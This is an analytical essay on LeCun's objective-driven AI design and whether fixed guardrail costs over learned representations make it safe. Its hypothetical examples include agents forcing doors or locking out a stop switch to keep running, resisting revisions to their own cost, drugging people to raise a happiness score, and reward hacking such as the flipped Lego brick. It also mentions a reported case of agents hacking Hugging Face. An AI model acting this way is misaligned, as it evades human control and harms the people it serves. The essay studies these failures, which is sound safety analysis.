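# Hardwired costs and learned critics in objective-driven AI: where misspecified objectives enter

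## The objective-driven architecture and its claim to safety by construction

Objective-driven AI is a design for machines that plan their own actions. An agent predicts the outcomes of its possible actions, assigns each outcome a number called a cost, and carries out the plan with the lowest total cost. Its designers write one part of the cost and keep it fixed, while a neural network learns the other part from experience. The design comes from Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning and was formerly chief AI scientist at Meta. He laid it out in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) and has since promoted it as a safer alternative to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots.

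LeCun argues that suitable terms in the fixed part of the cost make the agent safe by construction, because that part enters the calculation behind every planned action. Steven Byrnes, who works on AI alignment (the problem of building AI systems that pursue the goals their makers intend), disagrees. In *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he argues that the design might lead to controllable AI, but only if someone solves a hard technical problem centred on the fixed cost. Judging between them requires tracing the objective through each part of the machine to find where a wrong one could enter.

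### The modules

LeCun presents the 2022 paper as a vision and credits almost all of its ideas to earlier authors. His own contribution is how he combines them. Every module in the design is differentiable, and much of the planning depends on this because it lets the agent calculate how a small change in one module's output would raise or lower the final cost.

In the perception module, a trained network called the encoder turns raw data, x, from cameras and other sensors into a description of the state of the world, s = Enc(x). This description, the latent representation, is a list of numbers. Training determines its format, so no engineer decides in advance that the fifth number, for example, will stand for the distance to the nearest wall. LeCun wants the representation to keep only what matters for the task at hand.

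The world model, also a trained network, takes a state and a possible action and predicts the next state: s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]). It also estimates what the sensors missed. LeCun compares it to a simulator, but it works entirely in latent representations, so it predicts the next list of numbers rather than the next camera image. Since nobody can predict the world completely, he gives the model an extra input whose different values yield different plausible futures. In his view, designing and training world models is arguably the main obstacle to progress in AI over the coming decades, and he devotes much of the paper to it.

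Each state, perceived or predicted, goes to the cost module. Its output is a number that the agent tries to keep low, which LeCun calls "energy" and likens to discomfort. Half of the module computes the intrinsic cost, which designers fix in advance and training never changes. For a robot, LeCun suggests terms that rise with excessive force on the body, dangerous heat or a low battery, and a term that rewards a legged machine for standing up. He also suggests social terms, which would make human company and praise pleasant to the agent and human pain unpleasant. To prevent a drift towards bad behaviour, he writes, the intrinsic cost "must be immutable and not subject to learning".

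The other half is the critic, a trained network that predicts future intrinsic cost from a state. A planner can look only a limited number of steps ahead, and the critic estimates the cost after that. It learns from the agent's record of past states and the intrinsic costs that followed. The short-term memory stores this record as triplets of time, state and intrinsic cost, and includes states the agent imagined while planning as well as those it perceived.

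The actor module can produce actions in two ways. In what LeCun calls Mode-2, a planner searches for the action sequence with the lowest predicted cost. In Mode-1, a trained policy network maps the current state directly to an action, without using the world model or the cost. LeCun borrows the distinction from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who contrasted slow, deliberate thought with fast, automatic reactions.

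The configurator sits above all of these modules and adjusts them for the task at hand, partly by changing the weight of each cost term. LeCun calls it the most mysterious part of the proposal and leaves open how it could learn to break a complex task into subgoals.

In symbols, the total cost of a state is the intrinsic cost plus the critic's output, TC for "trainable cost":

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

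Each half of the cost is a weighted sum. The intrinsic cost is u₁IC₁(s) + … + uₖICₖ(s), and the critic's output is v₁TC₁(s) + … + vₗTCₗ(s). The functions IC₁ to ICₖ stay fixed for the life of the agent, while the configurator sets the weights u and v.

### One planning cycle

A cycle in Mode-2 begins when the perception module computes the current state, s[0]. The planner proposes a sequence of actions. The world model takes them one at a time and predicts the states that would follow, s[1] to s[T]. The cost module scores every predicted state, and the total for the plan is the sum of the scores:

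F = C(s[1]) + C(s[2]) + … + C(s[T])

The planner then improves its first proposal. It calculates how F would change if each action were slightly different, and shifts all the actions in the direction that lowers F. For discrete choices, such as left or right, LeCun suggests tree search or dynamic programming instead. The planner repeats the prediction, scoring and adjustment until it settles on a sequence with a low F. The agent executes only the first action, or the first few, stores the states and costs in memory, and plans again from its current sensor readings.

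Suppose a robot has to carry a tray to a table three steps away, and a person is standing in the direct path. One cost term equals the number of steps still to go, and a fixed term adds 10 for any state in which the robot touches someone. This example omits the critic for simplicity. On the direct route, the world model predicts 2, 1 and 0 steps to go, which sum to 3, and one collision, so the plan's total cost is 13. A sidestep followed by two steps forward leaves 3, 2 and 1 steps to go with no collision, for a total of 6, so the robot sidesteps. The planner recomputes the whole route each cycle, so if the person then walks away, the next plan takes that into account.

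Engineers have long used this procedure under the name of model-predictive control. LeCun notes that his design differs from the classical version in that "the world model and the cost function are learned". In the same paper, he insists that the intrinsic cost is immutable. These statements are compatible because only the critic's part of the cost is learned. The planner minimizes the total cost, C, which includes both the intrinsic cost and the critic.

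### Costs, rewards and two ways to end up with the wrong goal

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a number called reward and learns to maximize its total. A cost is a reward with the sign reversed. If r(s) = −C(s), the plan with the lowest summed cost is also the plan with the highest summed reward, so the agent behaves the same whether it minimizes cost or maximizes reward. LeCun's architecture is a form of model-based reinforcement learning, in which the agent also learns a model of its surroundings and uses it to plan. His critic is a value function, again with the sign reversed. In *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a talk at MIT, LeCun (2023) describes the trainable cost as equivalent to a critic in reinforcement learning.

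The similarity to reinforcement learning is easy to miss because LeCun urges researchers to give it up. In the Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) recommends model-predictive control instead, and would use reinforcement learning only to adjust the world model or the critic when a plan fails to produce the predicted outcome. He objects to learning by trial and error in the real world because it takes enormous numbers of attempts, some of them dangerous.

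In textbook reinforcement learning, an agent receives its reward from the environment and has no access to the formula behind it. LeCun's agent contains the formula for its intrinsic cost and applies it to its own estimate of the state, so it can score situations that have never occurred and calculate how to change a plan to lower that cost. These are real engineering advantages, but the formula can still measure the wrong thing, so the known failures of reward-driven agents carry over.

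One such failure is reward misspecification, in which the written cost or reward differs from what the designers want. For example, a call centre may want satisfied customers but pay its staff by the number of calls they finish per hour. The staff soon learn to hang up on people with complicated problems. The fault lies with whoever wrote the pay scheme, since the staff understood it correctly.

Goal misgeneralization can happen even when the training signal is correct. The agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a different goal from the one it was trained on. A new employee might learn the drive to work by following the number 12 bus, which passes the office. Every morning she gets correct feedback that she has arrived at work on time. Then the bus route changes, and she drives skilfully to the wrong side of town. Following the bus was a proxy goal, one that matches the intended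 goal in training but departs from it elsewhere.

In LeCun's architecture, people write the intrinsic cost and can misspecify it. Misgeneralization can occur only in a learned component, and the encoder, world model, critic and fast policy are all learned.

LeCun lists four ways to specify an agent's behaviour: program it directly, write an objective, train the agent to copy an expert, or have it infer an objective from what experts do. He argues that writing an objective is worth the risk of writing it badly, because it takes much less work than programming a complete behaviour and holds up better when conditions change, as the agent finds new ways to satisfy the objective. That is a fair point about engineering effort, but the same flexibility lets an agent with a flawed objective find ways to satisfy it that its designers never thought of and that a preprogrammed machine would not search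 for.

### "By design, not by fine-tuning"

LeCun bases his safety claim on a contrast with language models. An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. He argues that if each token has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of acceptable answers, an answer of n tokens remains acceptable with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. At e = 0.01, a 500-token answer would be acceptable less than 1% of the time. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that no later token can repair an earlier one, which poorly describes a model that checks and revises its work.

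His other complaint, which does not depend on the formula, is that fine-tuning gives an LLM only a tendency to behave well, and that tendency may not extend to unfamiliar requests. Developers fine-tune a model by training it further on examples of good answers or on people's ratings of its output.

The 2022 paper's discussion of the configurator mentions that fixed cost terms could implement safety guardrails. In later talks, guardrails became a separate component. At MIT, LeCun split the agent's objective into a task objective, which measures the distance to the goal, and a guardrail objective, which he defined as "immutable objective terms that ensure safety". The planner applies the guardrail terms to every state along a predicted trajectory, so a plan that ends well is still penalized if it passes through a dangerous state. If the agent plans at several levels, from "travel to Paris"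 down to single movements, guardrails apply at each level.

LeCun stated the claim more firmly over time. In the MIT slides, he concluded that guardrail objectives can make such systems safe. In the Harvard version eight months later, he added "by construction". In Paris in February 2025, he called for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". The blog Language Log transcribed this remark in *AMI not AGI?* (2025).

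LeCun made this claim most strongly in February 2026, in an argument with Yoshua Bengio. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, describes a "Scientist AI" that would predict the world without preferring any outcome, on the view that the danger comes from goals. After Bengio made a similar case at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi, LeCun answered that he would do the exact opposite. In his reply, reproduced in the blog post *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), LeCun wrote that no system can do anything useful without an objective, and that LLMs are unsafe precisely because they have none and merely imitate the people whose text they learned from. He argued that AI systems should have goals, including guardrails, and that engineers should build them so that they "can do nothing else but fulfilling the goals we give them".

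The argument for safety by construction is that every action results from a search that scores each candidate plan with the guardrail terms before the agent acts. If a plan would violate a guardrail, its cost goes up and the planner prefers another. Training cannot weaken the guardrail terms because it does not change them. Users cannot talk the agent out of them either, since they are part of the calculation rather than behavior learned from examples. The same terms also apply to requests unlike anything in the training data. On this view, the system does only what its human-written objectives allow.

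This argument identifies a real weakness of fine-tuning. It shows that an agent will choose actions with a low computed cost if it always plans and its planner always finds the best plan. For those actions to be safe, the world model must also predict the relevant consequences, and the guardrail terms, which are computed from a learned numerical representation of the situation, must be high when the situation is dangerous. The critic must not mislead the planner's search, and the fast policy must not act without that search. LeCun acknowledges part of this in both sets of slides, which list learning cost modules and planning with an inaccurate world model among the problems still to solve.

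LeCun's sketch of a safe chatbot shows how much can depend on the learned parts. In the MIT slides, a planner searches for a latent representation of a good answer that minimizes a task cost and three guardrail costs, which could separately cover factuality, toxicity and style. A language model then turns that representation into words. LeCun notes that cost minimization "gives guarantees" and that the system doesn't need reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual form of fine-tuning on people's ratings. But the guardrails score the representation rather than the text the user reads, so any guarantee about the text also requires the language model to render the representation faithfully, which it learns to do in training.

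LeCun said at Harvard that designers will find the right objectives through trial and error and tests in sandboxes (isolated environments from which a system should be unable to reach the outside world). He added that humanity already has long practice in designing objectives for people and for superhuman entities, through law-making. Legislators keep amending laws, however, because people keep finding ways around them. The reliance on trial and error is in slight tension with the claim that the architecture is "safe by construction". The two are compatible if the construction guarantees that the machine obeys its objectives and designers use trial and error to decide what those objectives should be, with freedom to rewrite the immutable terms from one version to the next.

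LeCun's recent comments on actual incidents raise the same issue. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, an interview for Fortune, Forlini (2026) asked him about incidents including OpenAI agents' hacking of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. He called the incidents "totally preventable" and blamed leaky, badly designed sandboxes. The agents, he said, were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". They were not built to his design, so the case does not test it. Still, if he is right about what happened, agents can follow their instructions exactly and break into another company's systems because the instructions left something out, which is reward misspecification. An architecture that guarantees obedience would make the wording of the objective matter even more.

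He has also softened the contrast with language models. In his 2024 slides he wrote that LLMs "cannot be made factual, non-toxic, etc." Park (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*, reports that at a press event in Seoul on October 12, 2026, he said developers can fine-tune LLMs so that they do not give dangerous answers, and that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. If fine-tuning can do that much, the advantage of fixed guardrails is a matter of degree that experiments would have to measure.

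### AMI Labs

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and now chairs AMI Labs, a company founded to build world models. The name comes from "advanced machine intelligence", the term he prefers to artificial general intelligence. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) puts its funding at $1.03 billion. In its public statement of aims, AMI Labs promises AI that is "controllable and safe" and describes agents that predict the consequences of their actions and plan action sequences "subject to safety guardrails". It intends to work in fields where reliability matters most, such as industrial process control, robotics and healthcare, and commits to open publications and open source.

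The statement does not name a specific guardrail, explain how to write one or report any tests. The company also has not explained what it plans to sell. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarizes a TechCrunch story from September, quotes Michael Rabbat, the company's vice president for world models, as saying that the company is in a "research and building phase".

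More has been published about the prediction side of the architecture. In June 2025, while LeCun was still at Meta, researchers there released V-JEPA 2, a model trained on more than a million hours of video. After further training on less than 62 hours of robot recordings, a version of it planned movements for robot arms in two laboratories where no data had been collected for it. The arms picked up and placed objects, with a picture of the desired result as the goal. Tech Times reported that preprints from LeCun's circle in late May 2026 supported the theory behind this kind of training but also showed that current models remain brittle. LeCun also has a research group at New York University. NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) reports that LeCun and three colleagues there developed a way for a world model to respond during planning when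 its predictions turn out wrong, for instance because an object weighs less than expected.

All of this work improves the agent's forecasts. LeCun's paper, his slides and the company's statement name the guardrails meant to evaluate those forecasts but give no formula for any of them.

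## The hardwired cost: what can be written as fixed code

LeCun requires that neither training nor "external modifications" change the intrinsic cost. Whether this rule makes an agent safe depends on what it keeps constant, because "hardwired" can mean three different things.

"Hardwired" can mean that the cost's formula never changes. For example, a robot's hunger term might equal 100 minus its battery percentage. An engineer writes this formula once, and the robot's learning does not alter it.

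"Hardwired" can also mean that the weights of a network inside the formula, the millions of numbers that determine its output, never change. Suppose a pain term uses a trained network that estimates from a camera image the probability that someone in it is in pain. If engineers freeze the network's weights, the same image will always get the same score, although nobody wrote down the rule behind it.

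It can also mean that what the number measures in the world never changes, which neither a fixed formula nor frozen weights can guarantee. Batteries lose capacity with age, so a half-full battery that once gave a robot four hours of work may give it two some years later, but the hunger term is 50 in both cases. Likewise, a frozen network that learned to recognize pain from bare faces will do worse in a ward where everyone wears a surgical mask.

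LeCun's rule covers the formula and the weights. His safety argument also requires the measurement to be accurate, because a guardrail protects people only if its cost goes up when they are in danger.

### Sensor readings and trained recognizers

LeCun's list of possible drives mixes quantities that a cheap instrument can read with others that no instrument can.

| Drive | What the code has to read | Where the reading comes from |
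|---|---|---|
| Hunger | Charge left in the battery | Battery gauge |
| Pain | Force on the body, temperature | Contact sensors, thermometers |
| Standing up | Height and tilt of the body | Joint sensors, gyroscope |
| Curiosity | How unsure the agent is of its own predictions | World model, which keeps learning |
| Caution with dangerous tools | Whether the object in its hand is dangerous | Trained recognizer |
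| Human company, praise, joy and pain | What people nearby do, say and feel | Trained recognizers |

Engineers could write the cost terms for hunger, pain and standing up today. In *Meta's AI guru LeCun*, a 2022 ZDNET interview, LeCun said that the cost term that makes a baby happy to stand is hardwired, but the baby has to learn how to stand. For a robot, the term might be the difference between its body's current height and its full standing height.

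Even these terms are simple to compute only for the present. A gauge can't measure the charge a battery will have in ten minutes. To score an imagined future, the planner has to compute the hunger term from the world model's prediction, which means extracting the battery level from a learned representation.

In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation, LeCun describes one form of curiosity as trying actions whose outcome the agent cannot predict with confidence. He gives the example of eight-month-old babies who throw toy after toy from a high chair and watch them fall. A programmer could write this drive in one line of code that lowers the cost of an action when the agent is unsure of the result. But the uncertainty comes from the world model and shrinks as the model learns, so the same code favours different behaviour over time, which a designer would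 want from curiosity but not from a guardrail.

The social drives need recognizers because no sensor measures joy or praise directly. Meta AI's blog post *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, published about four months before the 2022 paper, lists "violation of hard-coded behavioral constraints" as part of what the intrinsic cost covers. Some of these constraints also need recognizers. A speedometer is enough to check a speed limit, but a ban on frightening children requires a network that can recognize a frightened child.

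Measuring a quantity exactly does not help if it is the wrong quantity to score. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Ivaylo Popov and colleagues at DeepMind trained a simulated robot arm to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. One version of their reward depended on the height of the red brick's bottom face while the arm was not touching the brick. If the red brick were on top of the blue one, that face would be one brick's height above the table. The arm learned to flip the red brick upside down instead, which was an easier way to raise the face.

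The formula was fixed, involved no trained recognizer and used exact heights from the simulator. It still measured something other than stacking, so this is a clear case of reward misspecification. The arm learned by trial and error, whereas LeCun's agent would plan, but a planner searching for the best score under the same formula could also choose the flip. An engineer who sees the result can repair the formula, for example by scoring one brick's position relative to the other. That works when the mistake is visible, does little harm and is confined to a simulator.

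### Why simple drives can conflict with human control

In his May 2023 critique, Byrnes argues that hunger, pain and curiosity would cause trouble even if engineers measured them perfectly. He relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that an agent will usually achieve its goals better, whatever they are, by staying in operation, gathering resources and preventing others from changing those goals. He uses an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it is dead.

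Suppose the hunger term adds 10 for every hour a robot spends with a flat battery. The world model predicts a one-in-five chance that nobody will plug the robot in tonight, which would leave it flat for ten hours. Waiting for a person therefore has an expected cost of 0.2 × 10 × 10 = 20. If forcing the door of the charging room adds only 2 for effort, and no other term covers locked doors, the planner chooses to force the door. Byrnes also mentions a softer method, sweet-talking people into recharging the machine. A pain term leads to similar behavior if people might hurt the agent or fail to help it, and so does a curiosity term if they might not give it enough new things to do.

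Byrnes objects to deleting the three drives because an agent may need curiosity to learn at all, and because ordinary assignments raise the same problem. An agent designing a better solar cell, for example, would also benefit from more money, more computers and a guarantee that nobody will switch it off. He also doubts that treating machines well would be enough. Kindness works on most humans, he argues, because they have kind motives of their own, whereas a sociopath, who also feels hunger and pain, may cooperate only while it benefits them.

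Byrnes's argument applies to agents that can plan over days and predict what people will decide, which is the kind of machine LeCun hopes his architecture will lead to. Winning over its owner wouldn't help a robot arm that plans a few seconds ahead, with a world model that predicts only how objects move. LeCun has heard the argument before. A commenter on *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, an online analysis of the 2022 paper, points to a 2019 Facebook debate in which he discussed instrumental convergence with Russell and others. The commenter's impression was that LeCun thinks about safeguards that let people recover when an AI behaves badly, and hardly at all about giving it the right values.

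### A frozen judge of human happiness

LeCun's paper includes motives meant to make the agent kind, such as pleasure at the joy of people nearby, but it describes them in only a few phrases, so Byrnes had to guess how an engineer would build them in order to examine them. He invited LeCun to correct him.

In Byrnes's reconstruction, a robot with a camera and a microphone first moves about at random. Its makers send the recordings to paid workers, who rate each video frame from 1 to 10 on five questions: is the robot interacting with humans, are nearby humans experiencing joy, is the robot in human company, is someone praising it, and is someone in pain? A weighted average combines the five ratings into one score, which pain lowers. Engineers train a network, which Byrnes calls the Prosociality Score Model, to predict this score for any frame. They then freeze its weights and place it inside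 the intrinsic cost, where a higher score means a lower cost.

Byrnes then imagines an agent that straps people into beds and keeps them on a drip of morphine and heroin. In their delirium, they thank and praise the agent for leaving the drip on. He supposes that the network would give this scene 10 for interaction, 10 for joy, 10 for company, 10 for praise and 0 for pain. If the five scores are weighted equally and pain is subtracted, the total is 40. An ordinary dinner with friends might get 8, 7, 9, 2 and 1, for a total of 25, so the planner would choose the drip.

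This cost is immutable in both ways LeCun's rule covers, since nobody has altered the formula or the weights. The fault is in the questionnaire, which leaves out consent, health and freedom. The network answered the questions correctly. The people in the beds are in company, praising the agent and feeling no pain, so a conscientious worker labelling the scene might well have given the same answers. More training data would not fix the omission, and freezing the network makes it permanent.

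The network's answers can also be wrong, because the agent may end up in scenes quite unlike the labelled recordings, and a capable planner may even search for images that cause such errors. Changing the questions would not fix this second problem.

In a comment, Byrnes calls the heroin story an illustration of one of a nearly infinite number of odd cases in which the score would come out wrong. He doesn't predict that such an agent would buy heroin, but he guesses that some failure of this general type is likely. No experiment on an agent of LeCun's design has tested that guess. The example does show that a cost can, in principle, be both permanent and wrong.

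Peter McCluskey, one of several readers who proposed improvements, would start with a network that learns from large amounts of text and video, then have it rate how a typical person would feel in a given situation. Byrnes answered that a network trained only to predict video cannot do this until somebody uses human labels to train a classifier on top of it, and the result would be his own reconstruction with a better starting point. Another reader would score a plan by how people today, properly informed and free from manipulation, would judge its outcome. This would rule out the drip, since hardly anyone would agree to it beforehand. It would also require a network that can predict informed human judgements about situations nobody has faced, and no set of labelled video frames contains those judgements.

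Byrnes says LeCun's wording is easy to improve on, and he has proposals of his own that might work. But he says nobody, himself included, has an intrinsic cost that gives strong reason to expect a capable agent to be safe.

### Submission and empathy

In August 2025, LeCun named submission to humans and empathy as the two essential guardrails for AI, alongside many simpler ones. He was responding to Geoffrey Hinton. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports Hinton's advice to give AI "maternal instincts", so that it treats people as a mother treats her child. *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital* (midian182, TechSpot) quotes LeCun's reply on LinkedIn, in which he called Hinton's idea a simplified version of his own and said the guardrails would be "the AI equivalent of instinct or drives in animals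 and humans".

Hinton and LeCun disagree about submission, which LeCun makes one of the two pillars. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, Hinton said in the same speech that trying to keep machines permanently subservient won't work. He expects them to become much smarter than people and to find ways around any such control.

Part of submission is easy to code. A designer can add 1,000 to the cost for every second that a robot keeps moving after someone presses its stop switch, and the switch itself detects the press. The robot will then stop when someone presses it. But the robot also avoids the penalty if nobody reaches the switch, so if stopping would leave a task unfinished, a plan that includes locking the door has a lower total cost than one that leaves it open. To rule this out, the designer needs another term that penalizes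 interfering with people's ability to give orders, which a switch can't detect.

A fuller version of submission must also specify whose orders count. A hospital robot hears from doctors, patients, visitors and perhaps a thief, and their wishes conflict. It also has to work out what each person meant, since "get rid of those old files" could refer to a shelf or an archive. This requires trained networks for speech, identity and intention, and people have to decide what the right answers are before they can train those networks.

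An empathy term needs the same kind of recognizer as Byrnes's reconstruction and has similar gaps. In a discussion thread titled *Yann LeCun A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a reader worried that hard-coded costs, such as one on human pain, would lead a sufficiently advanced system straight to catastrophe. A term that adds up the pain of everyone nearby is zero in an empty room and high in a clinic where a nurse is vaccinating children. The designer presumably wants the robot to let her carry on, so the term must weigh pain now against illness later. Because LeCun's formula adds its terms together, someone must also decide how much weight pain gets relative to submission, for cases in which a patient in pain orders the robot to leave.

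### Simple prohibitions

LeCun's case is stronger for the simple guardrails. The Decoder lists two of his examples: a robot should not run people over, and it should not swing its arm around when people are nearby, especially if it is holding a kitchen knife. A programmer could write the second one as

G = v × n × k

where v is the speed of the arm, n is 1 if a person is within reach and 0 otherwise, and k is 10 if the robot is holding a knife and 1 if it isn't. The joint sensors supply v. The other two values seem to need trained recognizers, but there is a cheaper way. A laser scanner can set n to 1 whenever anything at all enters the area around the robot, and the designer can fix k at 10, as though every tool were a knife. Factories already protect workers with scanners and light barriers that stop a machine in this manner. The robot will also slow down for cats and office chairs, which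 is a nuisance but hurts no one.

A designer can therefore write a physical prohibition using a crude measurement that errs on the safe side. A crude measurement of human joy offers no such safety, because an agent that counts too many things as joy will pursue the wrong ones. This makes LeCun's low-level guardrails easier to hardwire safely than his social drives, even if the problem Byrnes describes remains unsolved.

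A simple prohibition can be useful even when it depends on a trained recognizer. In the conversation with Manyika, LeCun says that automatic emergency brakes in cars rely on convolutional networks, a type of image-recognition network he helped to invent, and that the brakes have reduced frontal collisions by 40% in Europe. They work without a theory of human welfare. However, their conditions are easier than those of a guardrail in a planning agent, because nothing in the car is searching for a route on which the network fails to notice a pedestrian.

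Prohibitions of this sort cover only the harms they list. A limit on arm speed doesn't constrain an agent that orders supplies or writes messages, and many of the harms such an agent could do have no simple physical measure. Some rules also need exceptions. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview *Yann LeCun*, LeCun said that the rules people live by sometimes have bad side effects, and that people must be able to break them when they obviously shouldn't apply. Judges can recognize such cases in human law, but nobody does this for a fixed cost term, so designers must either foresee the exception or accept the side effect.

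### A vision, open to revision

It would be unfair to fault the 2022 paper for lacking finished code, since every other module in it is also a sketch. LeCun told ZDNET that the paper was a working document, and that he could offer the basic principles of a rocket but not the details.

Byrnes anticipated this defence and rejects it. He argues that if someone published a plan to breed a new intelligent species and gave only a few vague sentences to whether it would care about people, the right response would be to stop the rest of the work until that question had an answer. He worries that researchers could finish, and even publish, a recipe for capable agents before anyone knows how to write a cost that makes them friendly. LeCun's own priorities lend this worry some support. *Safety Implications* points out that more than half of LeCun's paper deals with the world model, while the guardrails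 still have no published formula.

LeCun's answer to this worry is that AI will become safe through "iterative refinement", as cars and aeroplanes did (quoted in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, 2023, an online collection of his views). He thinks mistakes may hurt some people along the way but will not wipe out humanity. The intrinsic cost can be refined in this way even though it is immutable. A reader of Byrnes's critique suggested treating an immutable module as one that learns very slowly, because engineers revise it between versions of the machine. The reader wanted these revisions to be cautious and open to public oversight, with perhaps five years between major changes so that people could adjust.

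Such revision works only if the mistakes are small enough to survive and easy enough to diagnose, as with the flipped Lego brick. Byrnes doubts that a frozen network's errors will meet these conditions, because a patch for one strange situation does little to help in the next. LeCun expects designers to have time to make these revisions. Park reports that at a press event in Seoul in October 2026, LeCun said AI advances gradually in many separate fields, so an all-powerful machine cannot suddenly appear and take control.

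Revising the cost also requires the machine to allow it. An agent that predicts a change to its cost will use its current cost to evaluate the future after the change, so it may judge the change worth preventing. This matters only if the agent plans beyond the next revision and its world model includes the engineers who will make that revision. If LeCun is right that progress will be gradual, those engineers should see weak, clumsy attempts at resistance before they face a competent one.

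## Fixed costs over learned representations

The intrinsic cost (IC) in LeCun's design scores states that come from the perception module or the world model, both of which are trained networks. The agent therefore computes IC(Enc(x)), where IC is fixed and the encoder Enc is learned. If further training changes the encoder, the same scene can get a different cost even though IC has not changed.

In the discussion that followed his critique, Byrnes wrote that he was confused because the latent variables keep changing as the agent learns, while the cost module is supposed to stay the same. The mathematics of the training shows that his confusion was justified.

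### What training leaves open

LeCun prefers to train an encoder and a world model with the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), in which the world model learns to predict the encoder's latent representation of the next image. With this objective alone, the encoder can make prediction perfect but useless by giving every image the same list of numbers. Researchers call this collapse and prevent it by adding a second term to the loss, the number that training minimizes.

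Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, proposed a term called SIGReg for this purpose. It pushes the latent representations of many images towards an isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud of points with the same spread in every direction. To measure the fit, SIGReg projects the cloud onto random directions and compares each projection with a standard bell curve. Balestriero and LeCun argue that an even spread is the best preparation for tasks that nobody has chosen yet. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, used SIGReg to train a small world model for control, often shortened to LeWM. Its loss is

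L = ‖Pred(s[t], a[t]) − s[t+1]‖² + λ · SIGReg

where ‖v‖² is the sum of the squared entries of v, and λ sets the weight of the second term.

Now let R be any rotation of the latent space. Replace the encoder with Enc′(x) = R·Enc(x) and the world model with Pred′(s, a) = R·Pred(R⁻¹s, a), which turns a state back, makes the old prediction and turns the result forward again. The new prediction error is

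‖R·Pred(s[t], a[t]) − R·s[t+1]‖² = ‖Pred(s[t], a[t]) − s[t+1]‖²

because a rotation does not change lengths. SIGReg stays the same too, once averaged over its random directions, since no direction is special to it. The original pair of networks and the rotated pair have equal losses, so training can end at either. Which one it reaches depends on accidents such as the random starting weights.

In two dimensions, suppose a robot's encoder describes each scene by its hazard and its distance to the goal, scaled so that zero is average. An engineer hardwires the guardrail

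G(s) = max(0, s₁ − 0.5)

where s₁ is the first coordinate. A scene beside a hot stove reads (0.9, 0.2) and costs 0.4. The team then retrains the networks and gets an encoder turned by 90 degrees, which sends (hazard, distance) to (−distance, hazard). The same scene now reads (−0.2, 0.9) and costs 0. Meanwhile, a safe scene close to the goal, which used to read (0.1, −0.9) and cost nothing, reads (0.9, 0.1) and costs 0.4. The guardrail now penalizes the robot for reaching its goal. The world model predicts as well as before, so the loss gives no warning.

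A cost based on distance does not change under the same rotation. If the safe scene is the goal, its squared distance from the stove scene is 0.8² + 1.1² = 1.85 before the rotation and 1.1² + 0.8² = 1.85 after it. This holds only if the new encoder re-encodes the picture of the goal. If the engineer had saved the old numbers (0.1, −0.9) as the target, a robot exactly at its goal would be at a squared distance of 1.64 from that target.

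How much freedom remains depends on the loss. *Social-JEPA* (2026) points out that when the loss is the prediction error alone, a model with zero error keeps it under any invertible linear change of the latents, including stretches. Squared error with SIGReg allows only rotations and reflections. A loss that adds up absolute differences is more restrictive. Turning (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives about (0.71, 0.71), which raises the sum of the absolute values from 1 to 1.41. But swapping coordinates or changing their signs doesn't change that sum, so this loss still allows the 90-degree turn in the stove example, which is a swap with one change of sign. The argument fails for a quantity that the loss ties to an outside measurement. If training also penalized any gap between the first coordinate and a thermometer reading, the rotated encoder would have a higher loss.

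A better regularizer does not necessarily remove the rotational ambiguity. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, showed that SIGReg enforces its target only weakly, and replaced it with a term based on the lengths of the latent vectors and the angles between them. Their version trains faster and reaches higher accuracy. But rotation preserves lengths and angles, so the new term leaves the same ambiguity.

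In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) considered a world whose true variables are independent and Gaussian and change slightly, with Gaussian noise, from one moment to the next. They proved that an encoder with the lowest possible loss recovers these variables up to a rotation or reflection. They also proved that planning in the rotated representation gives the same plans as planning with the true variables, provided that the cost is rotation-invariant.

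That condition allows distances to an encoded goal but rules out nearly every guardrail. If a fixed function of a single state keeps its value under all rotations, it can depend only on the state's distance from the origin. Such a function could penalize unusual states, but it could not distinguish dangerous ones from successful ones.

The theorem also assumes favourable conditions. Klindt and colleagues trained encoders on images of a simulated two-joint arm. When the joint angles were sampled from a Gaussian, the learned representation matched them almost linearly, with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be perfect). When the images came from recordings of the arm pursuing goals, R² never exceeded about 0.5. With consecutive frames from those recordings, a linear readout recovered much of the first joint's angle but almost none of the second's. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (2026) adds that the uniqueness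 of the Gaussian does not extend to every space of directions and joint angles, which make up much of a robot's state.

Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026) explain in *DSReg* why the mixing matters for modules that act on one variable at a time. If a household robot's latent coordinate combines the positions of a cup and a knife, a correction meant for the cup also moves the knife. Their method looks for the rotation in which each latent variable affects as few observed quantities as possible. If no two variables affect exactly the same set of observations, and some further conditions hold, this recovers the individual variables up to their order and sign. The method improved editing, control, prediction and monitoring in simulated and rendered tests, but they have not tried it on a physical robot.

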